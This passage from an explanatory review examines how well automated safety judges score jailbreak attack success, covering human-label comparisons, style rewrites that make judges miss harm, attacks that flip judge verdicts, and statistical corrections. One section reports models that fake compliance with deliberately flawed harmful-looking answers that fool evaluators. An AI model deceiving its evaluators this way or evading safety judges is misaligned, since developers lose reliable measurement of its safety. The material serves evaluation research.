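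Some categories of harm are also harder to judge than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit material such as violence. This is not surprising, since whether financial advice is unsafe can depend on rules and circumstances that the text doesn't mention. In Song and colleagues' data from the DeepSeek model, another safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, agreed with the GPT judge on 91% of responses about financial theft and economic crime but only 22% of those that gave unlicensed legal or governance advice. A test with many prompts in the second category will have a less reliable score, even if the judge did well on average when its developers validated it.

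### Four judges against 6,642 human labels

The largest human check of these shifts comes from Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench and sent them to four open-weight models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They used five attack methods:

- direct requests, repeated to get several responses
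- GCG
- GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts to guide its search
- PAIR
- Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the characters in a prompt and tries up to 10,000 times

People then graded responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 (partial compliance with significant caveats) or more as harmful. As in HarmBench, a response could count as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice. The researchers graded 2,370 responses themselves. Workers hired through the data-labelling company Labelbox graded the other 4,272 after passing a quiz of ten examples. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the assignments, they agreed with 95% of the labels.

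They compared these labels with four judges from the research literature: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. They took equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses from each combination of model and attack, 2,746 in all, so that a judge would score 50% by guessing. Three of the judges were right 51%, 54% and 59% of the time overall. On responses to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B.

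A judge's accuracy on balanced data can be near 50% simply because its cut-off is too lenient. If it flags nearly everything but still gives harmful responses higher scores, a stricter cut-off would fix the problem. To test this, the researchers calculated the AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful response a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, and random scoring would give 0.5. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG, which is too low for any cut-off to make the judge reliable.

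Schwinn and colleagues also followed several attacks from their early steps to their late ones. Neither the human grades of harmfulness nor the judges' accuracy rose consistently as the attacks progressed. The researchers suggest that attacks mainly stop the model from refusing, and do not make its responses more harmful. This result may partly reflect how they selected responses, since people saw only those that a judge had rated harmful.

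The same preprint proposes a partial remedy called ReliableBench, which consists of the 41 of the 100 requests on which judges were most often right. Average accuracy on these was 70%, compared with 57% on the full set (or 53%, according to a caption in the preprint). The real improvement is probably smaller, because judges did well on some of the selected requests by luck. A tester who drops the hard requests also stops measuring the kinds of harm they cover.

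### How far does the near-chance result reach?

Schwinn and colleagues scored every response with another judge, a fine-tuned StrongREJECT grader, and sent only those that scored above 0.5 to human labellers. This saved a great deal of money, because most attempts end in a refusal, but it limits what we can conclude from the study.

The labels cannot be used to estimate how much harm judges miss in general, because no person saw the harmful responses that the StrongREJECT grader wrongly passed. In the worked example, this would be like checking the 20 flagged responses and ignoring the 380 that the judge passed. If only 2% of those 380 were harmful, the count would miss about eight successful attacks.

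Selection also makes the task harder than ordinary grading. For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals and the other 200 look harmful at first sight. A judge that classifies all the refusals and 57% of the others correctly has an overall accuracy of 91%, but researchers who label only the 200 will report 57% for the same judge.

The low figure still matters because an ASR counts only flagged responses. A judge that can't tell real compliance from apparent compliance among them estimates the rate poorly, however many refusals it grades correctly. These four judges are nearly useless for double-checking another judge's flags, but the figure doesn't show that they are nearly useless for grading a full set of responses.

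The preprint gives the total number of labels as 6,642 in most places and 6,442 in one. The lower figure is probably a typo, because the two batches of labels add up to 6,642 and the ICML abstract of *A Coin Flip for Safety* also gives that total.

A second, more important slip is in the preprint's breakdown of the data. It reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. If the counts are right, nearly four in five of the StrongREJECT grader's flags were false alarms, whereas if the percentages are right, that share were correct. The percentages are probably swapped, because the preprint also notes that the number of responses falls as the harmfulness grade rises, which fits the counts. The accuracy figures are unaffected, because the researchers balanced the data before calculating them.

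Finally, all four judges are specialised safety models, not the large general models that many developers now use. That alone makes the study's claim that judges perform no better than a coin toss too broad.

### A trained classifier and three small general models

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares the HarmBench classifier with three general models on 596 responses. Three people had labelled each response for HarmBench's validation set, and Gao used the majority label. The general models received a short instruction to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the response complied with the harmful request.

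The last column of the table shows the ASR each judge would give for these 596 responses, calculated from Gao's published rates. The ASR based on the human labels is 45%.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.901 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.621 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.571 | 3% |

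The classifier catches nearly all the harmful responses but also flags some harmless ones. The general models are usually right when they flag a response, but they miss between a third and nearly all of the harmful ones. Missing harmful responses is the more dangerous error for a release decision, because a developer who used Qwen2.5-3B would see an attack success rate of 3% where people would find 45%.

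Three features of the study favour the classifier. Its developers built this dataset to validate it, so there is little distribution shift. Gao did not tune the instructions for the general models, and a better prompt might have raised their recall. The largest general model had about 7 billion parameters, and none was a frontier model. The results give reason to be cautious about using small general models as judges with a quick prompt, but they don't show that trained classifiers are better than general models as a class.

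The HarmBench classifier is also one of the four judges that Schwinn and colleagues tested. It was right on 90% of Gao's responses but on as few as 45% of Schwinn's, which shows that a judge's accuracy on one set of responses may not carry over to another.

False-positive rates don't carry over easily either. In Gao's data the classifier wrongly flagged 52 of 326 harmless responses, or 16%. At that rate it would flag about 64 of the 400 responses in the worked example even if the target model had refused every request, so the developer could hardly have got a score of 5%. Gao's rate is probably too high for this case because Gao's harmless responses include many close calls, while a well-trained target model mostly produces plain refusals. Anyone who wants to correct an ASR with a judge's known error rates has to account for such differences first.

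### Do larger judges miss less?

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) includes some of the comparison with stronger models that Gao left out. Eight general models labelled the same 900 responses from Qwen 2.5 7B, and another 900 from Gemma 3 12B, as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish.

On the first set, the judges labelled between 1.0% and 24.8% of answers as compliance. The three lowest figures came from the three smallest conventional models, which have 8 or 9 billion parameters. These models mostly labelled harmful answers as evasive rather than as refusals, especially when the attack had framed the answer as fiction or history. On the second set, Llama 3.1 8B found no cases of compliance, while Claude Opus 5 found 179.

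The overall agreement rate did not reveal this failure. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same label as the study's reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of the second set, because most of the responses were refusals and both models labelled them correctly. Bin Safi recommends publishing the number of labels in each class next to any agreement figure. This takes no extra work, and most testers who saw a zero in the compliance column would read some of the responses themselves.

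The five stronger judges agreed more closely, but the compliance rates they reported still ranged from 12.2% to 24.8% on the first set and from 7.4% to 19.9% on the second. Even these figures may be too low. Four volunteers labelled samples from both sets, and after weighting, their labels implied compliance rates of 27% and 28%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 17% and 15% on the same responses. The samples carry about as much information as 59 and 33 independent labels, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, though the human estimate was higher on both sets. Model size doesn't fully explain the differences between judges, since a 21-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers reported slightly more compliance than the 117-billion-parameter model in the same family.

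### Two standard judges on 5.27 million responses

Collecting millions of human labels is too expensive, but researchers can cheaply compare two judges with each other on that many responses. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran two standard judges on 5,269,564 responses. The judges' results differed by as much as 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 points for some target models, and sampling noise is negligible with that many responses.

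The gap in strictness between two judges varies, so they can rank attacks differently. If one were always 20 points stricter, researchers could use either to decide which attack is stronger. As it is, an attack can look better than its rival only because the chosen judge is lenient with the kind of text the attack produces. In an appendix, Beyer and colleagues describe a comparison of models in which the difference was statistically significant according to a judge but not according to human labels.

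The 5.27 million responses have no human labels, so the gaps can't show which judge was right, or whether either was. Four of the researchers who measured these gaps also worked on *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so the two papers are not fully independent. But Song and colleagues found even larger gaps with other judges, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one laboratory's methods.

### Why a panel of judges is no cure

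Many researchers respond to unreliable judges by using several and taking the majority verdict. As with repeated verdicts from one judge, this works well only if the errors are independent. If they are, the majority of three judges that are each right on 80% of responses is right on about 90%. But if all three misgrade the same 15% of responses, and only their remaining errors are independent, the majority is right on only 84%, even though each judge is still right on 80%. Adding more judges that misgrade those same responses could not raise that above 85%.

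The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that safety judges do share many of their errors. Schwinn and colleagues measured agreement among the judges with a concordance score,

$$S(x) = 1 + p_x\log_2 p_x + (1-p_x)\log_2(1-p_x)$$

where p_x is the share of judges that flag response x. With four judges, the score is 1 if all of them agree, 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. The researchers averaged it over all the responses to each harmful request and compared it with the judges' accuracy. For several requests the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

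They also checked each judge's accuracy on the responses that every other judge had got wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from its usual 54% to 17%, and another's from 59% to 30%, whereas independent errors would have left accuracy unchanged. Averaging the judges' scores didn't produce a clear relationship with the human grades either. Shared errors are probably more common here than in ordinary grading because the sample consists of responses that one judge had already flagged, but those are the responses for which a tester would most want a second opinion.

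Some panels have the opposite problem and rarely agree. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three judges with 4, 8 and 27 billion parameters to grade about 280,000 responses. They were unanimous on only about 22%, and pairs of them agreed on 36% to 53%. If every verdict had only two options, three judges deciding by coin toss would be unanimous 25% of the time, slightly more often than these were. The responses come from fifteen benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, so the figures don't measure safety judging alone. Still, disagreement on this scale looks more like the judges interpreting the instructions differently than like random error. A majority vote hides this disagreement from readers who see only the final score. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which found only moderate correlations between its judges, reports results under several judges separately, which at least makes the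 disagreement visible.

The rule for sending cases to human reviewers also matters. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) used three open-weight judges to label each response from 31 models as safe or unsafe, and human reviewers saw only responses that had no majority or were flagged as uncertain. Three yes-or-no verdicts always produce a majority, so a person would see a response only if a judge failed to give a usable verdict or the case was flagged. Reviewers would not see errors that the judges shared and made confidently. A tester with a fixed budget for human labels should spend part of it on a random sample of unanimous verdicts, including unanimous passes.

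### When strong judges do well

Several recent studies are much more encouraging. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 general-purpose models with five kinds of grading prompt on eight tasks, such as detecting malicious code, illegal advice and leaked personal information. They measured performance with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are. GPT-4o reached 0.96 when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, and several open-weight models with 32 billion parameters or more also did well. For comparison, the HarmBench classifier scored 0.90 in Gao's study.

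The test set was small, with 534 items. One person labelled all of them, so we can't tell how closely another careful reader would have agreed. Only 34 items were jailbreak attempts, and two of the eight tasks had nothing to do with harm. The study shows that a strong model with a good prompt can apply one person's criteria to fairly clear cases, but it provides little evidence about adversarial ones.

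*Chain of Risk* (2026) compared judges with more than one human annotator on 80 examples balanced across labels. On final responses, kappa between judges and annotators was 0.74. Their severity scores correlated at 0.82, slightly higher than the 0.78 between annotators.

Similar totals are weak evidence that a judge agrees with humans on individual responses. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o labeled 150 of 300 responses unsafe and human graders labeled 136 unsafe. Because errors in opposite directions cancel in the totals, GPT-4o and the humans could have disagreed on anywhere from 14 to 286 responses. If the errors do cancel, the attack success rate will be about right, but a developer who studies the flagged responses to repair the model may be studying the wrong ones.

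### What would make the two bodies of evidence compatible?

The simplest explanation is that good judges are accurate on ordinary responses but much less accurate on the contested ones that attacks produce. The encouraging studies used balanced sets with few attacks, while Schwinn and colleagues kept only responses that had misled or convinced another judge. The same judge could produce both results, as the example of 1,000 responses showed.

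A second possibility is that the discouraging studies mostly tested weak judges. The gap between small and large models in Bin Safi's study supports this, but Qwen2.5-7B did badly in one study and well in another. It had an F1 score of 0.29 in Gao's study, yet in Biskupski and Kleber's it was the only model with 8 billion parameters or fewer to pass the first round, which required an average of at least 0.85. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the responses, the prompt or the way the researchers ran it. Gao asked for a single word and used a compressed version of the model, while Biskupski and Kleber also asked for an explanation.

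Gao recommends using a dedicated classifier as the judge, but in Biskupski and Kleber's tests all the specialised models did worse on average than Qwen2.5-7B, and one family was close to random guessing. The specialised models had learned fixed definitions of unsafe content and could not adapt well when the prompt set new criteria, such as harm to a brand's reputation. A classifier is therefore a sensible choice only when the tester's definition of harm matches the one it learned. Some of the low accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* may have the same cause, because a judge trained to detect unsafe content is doing a slightly different task from a person grading compliance.

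People disagree about difficult cases, which also limits how well any judge can do. When two of Bin Safi's volunteers labelled the same responses, they agreed on 85% in one set and 79% in the other. The volunteers agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash less than half the time when it labelled a response evasive. Part of the apparent judge error on such responses comes from an unclear definition of harm, which a better model won't fix.

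Schwinn and colleagues have released their data, so someone could fairly easily run GPT-4o and newer models on the same labelled responses, with prompts that match the human grading scale and ask for reasoning before the verdict. If those judges reached 90%, weak judges and poor prompts would explain most of the near-chance result. If they stayed near 60%, the responses themselves would be the problem. Either way, someone would need to label a random sample of the responses that the first judge passed, because the existing labels cover none of them.

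## Does a judge respond to the harm or to the wording?

Judges respond to both the harm and the wording. In some experiments, researchers reworded responses without changing their content, and verdicts changed. In others, they changed the definition of harm, and most verdicts stayed the same. A judge can agree with people on familiar material and still have either problem, because it may have learned to recognise features that usually accompany harm.

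Measurement researchers would call this a question of construct validity, or whether a score measures what people claim it measures. A test can be reliable, giving consistent results, without being valid. A bathroom scale, for example, may show the same figure every morning, but it doesn't measure height.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to attack success rates. It distinguishes the judge J from the success criterion s(R; P), which equals 1 when response R to prompt P is actually behaviour the tester wants to prevent. The tester wants to know how often s equals 1, but can usually observe only how often J equals 1.

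An evaluation can go wrong because the judge applies the criterion badly or because the criterion itself is poor. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply this precise definition perfectly, but the score would not measure safety. Comparing the judge with human labels would not expose the mistake if the labellers followed the same definition. Most jailbreak studies use a less absurd criterion, counting a model as safe if it refuses, but refusal is not the same as safety either.

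### The same content in a different style

*Know Thy Judge* reports that the share of harmful responses that judges missed rose by up to 24 percentage points when the responses were rewritten in a different style. The researchers took 100 labelled responses from JailbreakBench, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a formal news report and a story. They told the model to keep the meaning, keywords and information. A human annotator then labelled the new versions and agreed with the original labels on 99% to 100% of them.

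Four trained safety classifiers graded every version. The table shows the false negative rate, the share of harmful responses that each judge passed.

| Judge | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

There were only 50 harmful responses, so the HarmBench classifier's 24-point rise means it missed 18 instead of 6, and WildGuard's rise comes from just five responses. The effect on a reported score could still be large. Including false alarms, the HarmBench classifier flagged 55 of the 100 original responses but only 39 of the stories, so a tester using it would think an attack that produces stories was much weaker than one that produces plain answers. This may help explain why the trained classifier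 in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison found no successes for the science-fiction attack.

The stories may not have been as useful to an attacker as the originals. In the published example, a list of ways to infiltrate a government agency becomes gothic prose about wolves and shadows. The methods are still recognisable, so the annotator had good reason to keep the label, but a reader would get less practical help from the story. The experiment shows that style changes a judge's verdicts when people see the same harm, but whether people should see the same harm depends on what the label is meant to measure.

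An adversary can also flip a judge's verdict without removing the harmful content. In *Know Thy Judge*, such attacks led at least one judge to classify every harmful response as safe.

### Software for testing a judge

RAND, an American research organisation, has released open-source software that lets testers look for such effects in their own judge. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe how it takes a sample of responses, has a language model alter them, and compares the judge's verdicts with the ones it should give. A person can accept, edit or reject each altered response first. The checks cover:

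- **Label flip.** The topic and structure stay the same, but the content changes so that the correct verdict reverses.
- **Layout.** The text gains or loses blank lines, extra spaces or indentation.
- **Paraphrase and length.** The same content appears in different words, or in a longer or shorter version.
- **Repetition.** The judge grades the same response several times.
- **Graded scales.** For judges that give marks, the software creates examples at each level of the scale.
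- **Agent transcripts.** For models that carry out tasks in many steps, the software edits the record to add or remove a violation.

The label flip is essential alongside the other checks because a judge that flagged everything would pass every test of layout and paraphrase, and would fail only when the harm was removed.

Dev and colleagues tried the software on four general models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On HarmBench responses, the judges gave the expected verdict 50% to 62% of the time after layout changes and 72% of the time after paraphrasing. They conclude that changes in formatting disrupt judges' verdicts more than changes in wording do.

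The evidence for that is thin. On HarmBench responses that the software had only duplicated, the judges gave the expected verdict just 68% of the time, so most of the errors were unrelated to layout. On FORTRESS, a benchmark of national-security and public-safety risks, the order was reversed, with the judges scoring 73% to 83% after layout changes, 58% after paraphrasing and 83% on duplicates. The experiments used about 10 to 16 examples per benchmark, so one verdict could move a judge's score by as much as ten points. Dev and colleagues call their results preliminary.

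In the label-flip test on FORTRESS, the judges gave the expected new verdict only half the time, which suggests that they often missed a change in the harm itself. This result would be more worrying if it were reliable, but a model wrote the altered responses and the human reviewer accepted them without edits, so the correct verdict may not always have changed as clearly as intended. In agent transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 planted violations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 of 16 corrected transcripts. A tester should therefore run the checks on the kind of material the judge will grade, with far more examples than Dev and colleagues used.

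### Whose definition does the judge apply?

Testers usually assume that a general model will follow the definition of harm in its grading instructions. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 13 judges, of which ten were general models and three were trained for safety. The judges mostly labelled users' requests as safe or unsafe, but the results were consistent when they graded responses instead.

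Giving the judges an ordinary safety definition changed their accuracy by no more than about two percentage points compared with giving them none. The definition resembled the policies of large AI developers, so the judges had probably learned something close to it in training.

The researchers then changed the definitions of safe and unsafe. One made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even a question about where to find help with self-harm. On a set of 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did, and accuracy fell by up to 15 points.

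Two further experiments suggest that the judges understood the rules but did not apply them. In the first, the definition made only ball sports unsafe. Most judges followed it perfectly, but Anthropic's Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, got 15% to 45% of verdicts wrong when the text was unsafe by ordinary standards but had nothing to do with ball sports. The second experiment kept the two altered safety definitions but removed the word "safety" and asked the judges to sort requests into class 1 and class 2. The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts as before. The words "safe" and "unsafe" seem to trigger a definition from training that the written instructions only partly override.

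Judges responded more readily to new facts. The researchers collected 194 requests that depend on slang or events from after July 2024, which most of the judges' training data was unlikely to cover. A short explanation of the term raised the average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. Explanations did not consistently help on the multilingual requests, where the training data probably already covered most of the terms. The judges changed their verdicts more often on requests with rare words, which is consistent with new information affecting verdicts mainly where the training data covered little.

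A developer whose policy differs from those of the large laboratories may therefore get a score that reflects their policies more than its own. For example, a children's education company might forbid material that a general chatbot can provide. The company could test the judge on requests whose correct label differs between the two policies and see which policy it follows. Neutral labels such as 1 and 2 may help the judge adapt, but Alloula and colleagues warn that a more adaptable judge is also more vulnerable to incorrect information in its prompt. They tested only two realistic changes of definition, and some judges adapted better than others. A tester should therefore check its own judge and policy instead of relying on the average.

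### Six judges and six questions

Judges also differ from one another in what they take "safe" to mean. For *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, six judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response:

- Does it refuse?
- Is it safe?
- Is it helpful?
- Does it explain its decision?
- Does it give warnings?
- Does it take account of the user's culture?

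Of the English responses, 300 gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made automated decisions about people, and another 56 dealt with more obvious harms such as violence. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does but works with more than two graders. The judges' safety ratings had an alpha of 0.60 for the obvious harms and −0.04, slightly worse than chance, for the regulated advice. The judges still gave matching answers about 74% of the time on the regulated advice, because most of them called nearly everything safe.

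Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the same responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. The judges interpreted the responses correctly but applied different rules, so more careful reading would not settle this kind of disagreement. The tester has to decide whether a chatbot may give financial advice and write that decision into the criterion.

A judge's consistency can also be uninformative. GPT-4o-mini gave the regulated-advice responses the same safety verdict in all six languages tested, but only because it gave every response that verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less consistent. In one case it passed an English answer that carried no warning and failed the Hindi translation for lacking one.

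The paper describes judges as poor at identifying unsafe advice, but it has no human labels to compare them with, so it shows only that the judges disagree, not which were wrong. The comparison with violence also makes the judges look better than it should, because the target model mostly answered those requests with refusals or standard disclaimers, which are easy to grade. The judges might have disagreed more about real instructions for violence.

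### Compliance and usable harm

Two testers can agree on which topics are harmful and still disagree about what a response must do to count as a success. Suppose a bakery's chatbot must never reveal the recipe for its ginger biscuits, and a tester tries 100 times to get it.

| What the chatbot does | Responses |
|---|---|
| Refuses | 70 |
| Agrees to help, then talks about the history of ginger | 8 |
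| Gives a recipe that doesn't work | 12 |
| Gives the real recipe | 10 |

For the same set of chatbot responses, the attack success rate is 30% if any response without a refusal counts, 22% if the chatbot has to make a real attempt at a recipe, and 10% if the recipe has to work.

The 22% measures intent, meaning whether the chatbot tries to do what it should refuse. HarmBench uses a similar rule, which is useful because models improve. A chatbot that gives a faulty recipe today may give a correct one after an upgrade, and a tester who counted only working recipes would get no warning.

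The 10% measures usefulness, and the bakery's owner needs it to know how often the secret has leaked. It is harder to determine than the rate of attempts. A judge can recognise an attempted recipe by reading it, but to separate the 12 faulty recipes from the 10 real ones, it must know the recipe or have someone bake the biscuits. A tester could report both figures, which would show whether a low success rate comes from refusals or from poor answers.

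### Empty jailbreaks

Many success rates published before StrongREJECT came from the loosest of these rules, which counted useless answers as successes. Souly and colleagues called these answers "empty" jailbreaks. They compared graders' scores with human scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for responses to 17 jailbreaks. Refusal-phrase matching overstated the average score by 0.48, and the grading prompt from the PAIR attack by 0.15. The average scores from the StrongREJECT rubric and the HarmBench classifier were both within about 0.01 of the human average.

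Refusal matching also tended to reverse the human ranking of the jailbreaks, with a rank correlation of −0.39. The researchers argue that this happens because the changes that stop a model from refusing also make it less capable. In two experiments designed to isolate this effect, jailbroken prompts significantly reduced the model's ability to answer. A grader that ignores answer quality can therefore rate an attack as very successful even when it gives the attacker little useful help. The models in the study are old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

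A response can score high on StrongREJECT without being dangerous, because a false answer can also be specific and convincing. To make responses easy to check and safe to publish, Souly and colleagues also chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so even a perfect answer may give an attacker nothing they couldn't find with a search engine.

### Answers that only look harmful

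Some models can produce convincing but useless answers on purpose. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues gave more than 80 models harmful requests and let them refuse, comply, or pretend to comply with an answer that sounded harmful but was deliberately flawed. Many models often chose to pretend. This preference varied even within model families, and the researchers found no clear cause. Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 tended to pretend, but Grok 3 did not. GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did.

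They then instructed the models to fake their answers, removed the responses that still refused, and gave the rest to eight judges. The fakes fooled every judge to some degree, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones. The StrongREJECT rubric failed even with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Llama Guard did best, which the researchers attributed to its tendency to miss harmful responses in general. In one example, a model gave instructions based on two chemicals that don't exist. A reader without the right expertise could easily mistake such an answer for a real one.

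These experiments don't show how often models fake answers in ordinary safety tests, because the researchers offered faking as an option in the first, with examples, and asked for it directly in the second. They also cite reports from OpenAI and Anthropic of models that appeared to comply with a jailbreak but gave a safe answer, which caused errors in automated grading. The problem therefore occurs outside these experiments, but the reports don't include a rate that a tester could use to adjust a score.

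For open-weight models, a tester can examine the model's internal activity as well as its text. Panfilov and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on that activity, to detect dishonesty. In three models with 32 billion parameters, the probes flagged more than 99% of the answers the models had been told to fake and fewer than 5% of ordinary answers. To confirm that the probes were detecting deliberate errors, the researchers also tested them on mathematics problems with a harmful theme, where anyone can check the answer. The probes for the same three models had F1 scores between 0.73 and 0.96 on these problems, but those for most of the smaller models scored much lower.

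In a release test, faked answers make a model look less safe than it is and make real failures harder to find. If a judge flags 20 responses and 15 are fakes, the developer has to pick out the five real leaks from answers designed to look like them. The developer may also be tempted to dismiss all 20, and the judge's verdicts would not show that five were real.

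## Can statistics repair a flawed judge?

Statistics can correct an attack success rate for a judge's average errors if people label a sample of responses like those in the test. No correction can identify which of the 20 flags are wrong, though, and some corrected scores are so uncertain that averaging the human labels alone would be more informative.

Testers cannot correct a judge's score using only its overall rate of agreement with human labels. Suppose a judge flags 5% of responses as harmful and agrees with careful human labels on 95% of all responses. The true rate of harmful responses is zero if all the judge's errors are false alarms, and 10% if they are all missed harm. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, in general, a judge with agreement rate r can misstate a score by as much as 1 − r in either direction. Testers therefore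 have to measure sensitivity and specificity separately, using a calibration set, a sample of responses with both human labels and the judge's verdicts.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let θ be the true share of harmful responses and p the share that the judge flags. The judge flags harmful responses at a rate equal to its sensitivity (Se) and harmless ones at a rate of one minus its specificity (Sp), so

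$$p = \theta\,Se + (1-\theta)(1-Sp)$$

The first term counts the harmful responses it catches and the second its false alarms. Collecting the terms in θ gives

$$p = \theta\,(Se + Sp - 1) + (1 - Sp)$$

and solving for θ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The Llama-3-70B judge from JailbreakBench flagged 42.0% of responses, with a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 88.4%. The formula corrects that rate to 0.304/0.829, or 36.7%, which is the share that people had labelled harmful. The match is exact because the error rates come from the same 300 responses. On new responses, the accuracy of the correction depends on the judge still making errors at those rates.

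The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses at the same rate. Dividing by a small J magnifies any random error in p, so the correction is less precise for weaker judges.

### Two corrections of the same 5%

In the worked example, the judge flagged 20 of 400 responses. The estimate of the true rate depends on the judge's error rates. The table applies those of two judges that Gao tested, reconstructed from their published precision and recall on 270 harmful and 326 harmless responses.

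| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported ASR | Corrected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 99.1% | 5% | 25% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 84.0% | 5% | −13% |

If Qwen2.5-7B had these error rates in the worked example, about 99 of the 400 responses would be harmful. It would have caught 17 of them, and the other 82 would be among the 380 responses it passed.

The estimate of 25% is very imprecise. J is only 0.165, so the correction multiplies the sampling error of the 5% by about six. Even if the developer knew the error rates exactly, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 12% to 38%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends an interval that also allows for uncertainty in the error rates. With Gao's 596 labels, that interval runs from about 10% to 42%. The developer would learn that 5% is far too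 low, but not whether the model complies with one harmful request in ten or four in ten.

The corrected ASR for the HarmBench classifier is negative, which is impossible, because the classifier flagged only 5% of these responses, far below its false positive rate of 16% in Gao's data. Those error rates can't apply here, probably because most of the 400 responses are plain refusals. Lee and colleagues cut off their intervals at 0 and 1. A developer who did the same with this estimate would report a corrected ASR of 0%, the best possible safety result, and hide the evidence of a problem with the calibration.

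To correct the 5%, the developer needs to know the classifier's specificity on these responses precisely. If it is 97%, the corrected ASR is 2.1%, and if it is 99%, the corrected ASR is 4.1%. In a calibration set with 100 harmless responses, specificities of 97% and 99% differ by about two false alarms.

### Why multiplying by precision is not enough

Gao suggests a simpler correction for judges that flag too much: multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision to remove the expected false alarms. On Gao's own data, this works well for the HarmBench classifier, lowering the reported ASR from 53% to 44%, close to the 45% of responses that people had labelled harmful.

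It leaves out the harmful responses that the judge missed. The exact relationship is

$$\theta = \mathrm{ASR} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{sensitivity}}$$

so multiplying by precision alone is nearly right if sensitivity is close to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, with a precision of 94%, it would change the 5% in the worked example to 4.7%, when the Rogan–Gladen estimate is 25%. Gao acknowledges that a precision correction does not fix low recall, but still recommends that every paper reporting an ASR give the precision-corrected figure as well.

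Precision also falls as harm becomes rarer, as it did for the Llama-3-70B judge. For any judge,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\theta\,Se}{\theta\,Se + (1-\theta)(1-Sp)}$$

The classifier's precision was 0.835 on Gao's data, where 45% of the responses were harmful. If only 5% were harmful and its error rates stayed the same, it would flag 20% of responses and its precision would drop to about 0.24. A tester who multiplied that 20% by the published 0.835 would report an ASR of 16.7%, more than three times the true rate.

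Gao avoids this problem by recommending that testers measure precision on a labelled part of the same data. This is easy in the worked example, because a person can read all 20 flagged responses and count the correct flags. The developer should read them anyway to find the failures to repair. But reading them does not reveal the harm in the 380 responses that the judge passed, which is most of the harm with a judge like Qwen2.5-7B.

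### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to correct a score is to start from the human labels and use the judge to make them more precise. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as prediction-powered inference (PPI), and later refined it as PPI++. People label a random sample of the test's own responses, and the judge grades all of them. The PPI++ estimate is

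$$\hat\theta = H_{\text{lab}} + \lambda\,(F_{\text{rest}} - F_{\text{lab}})$$

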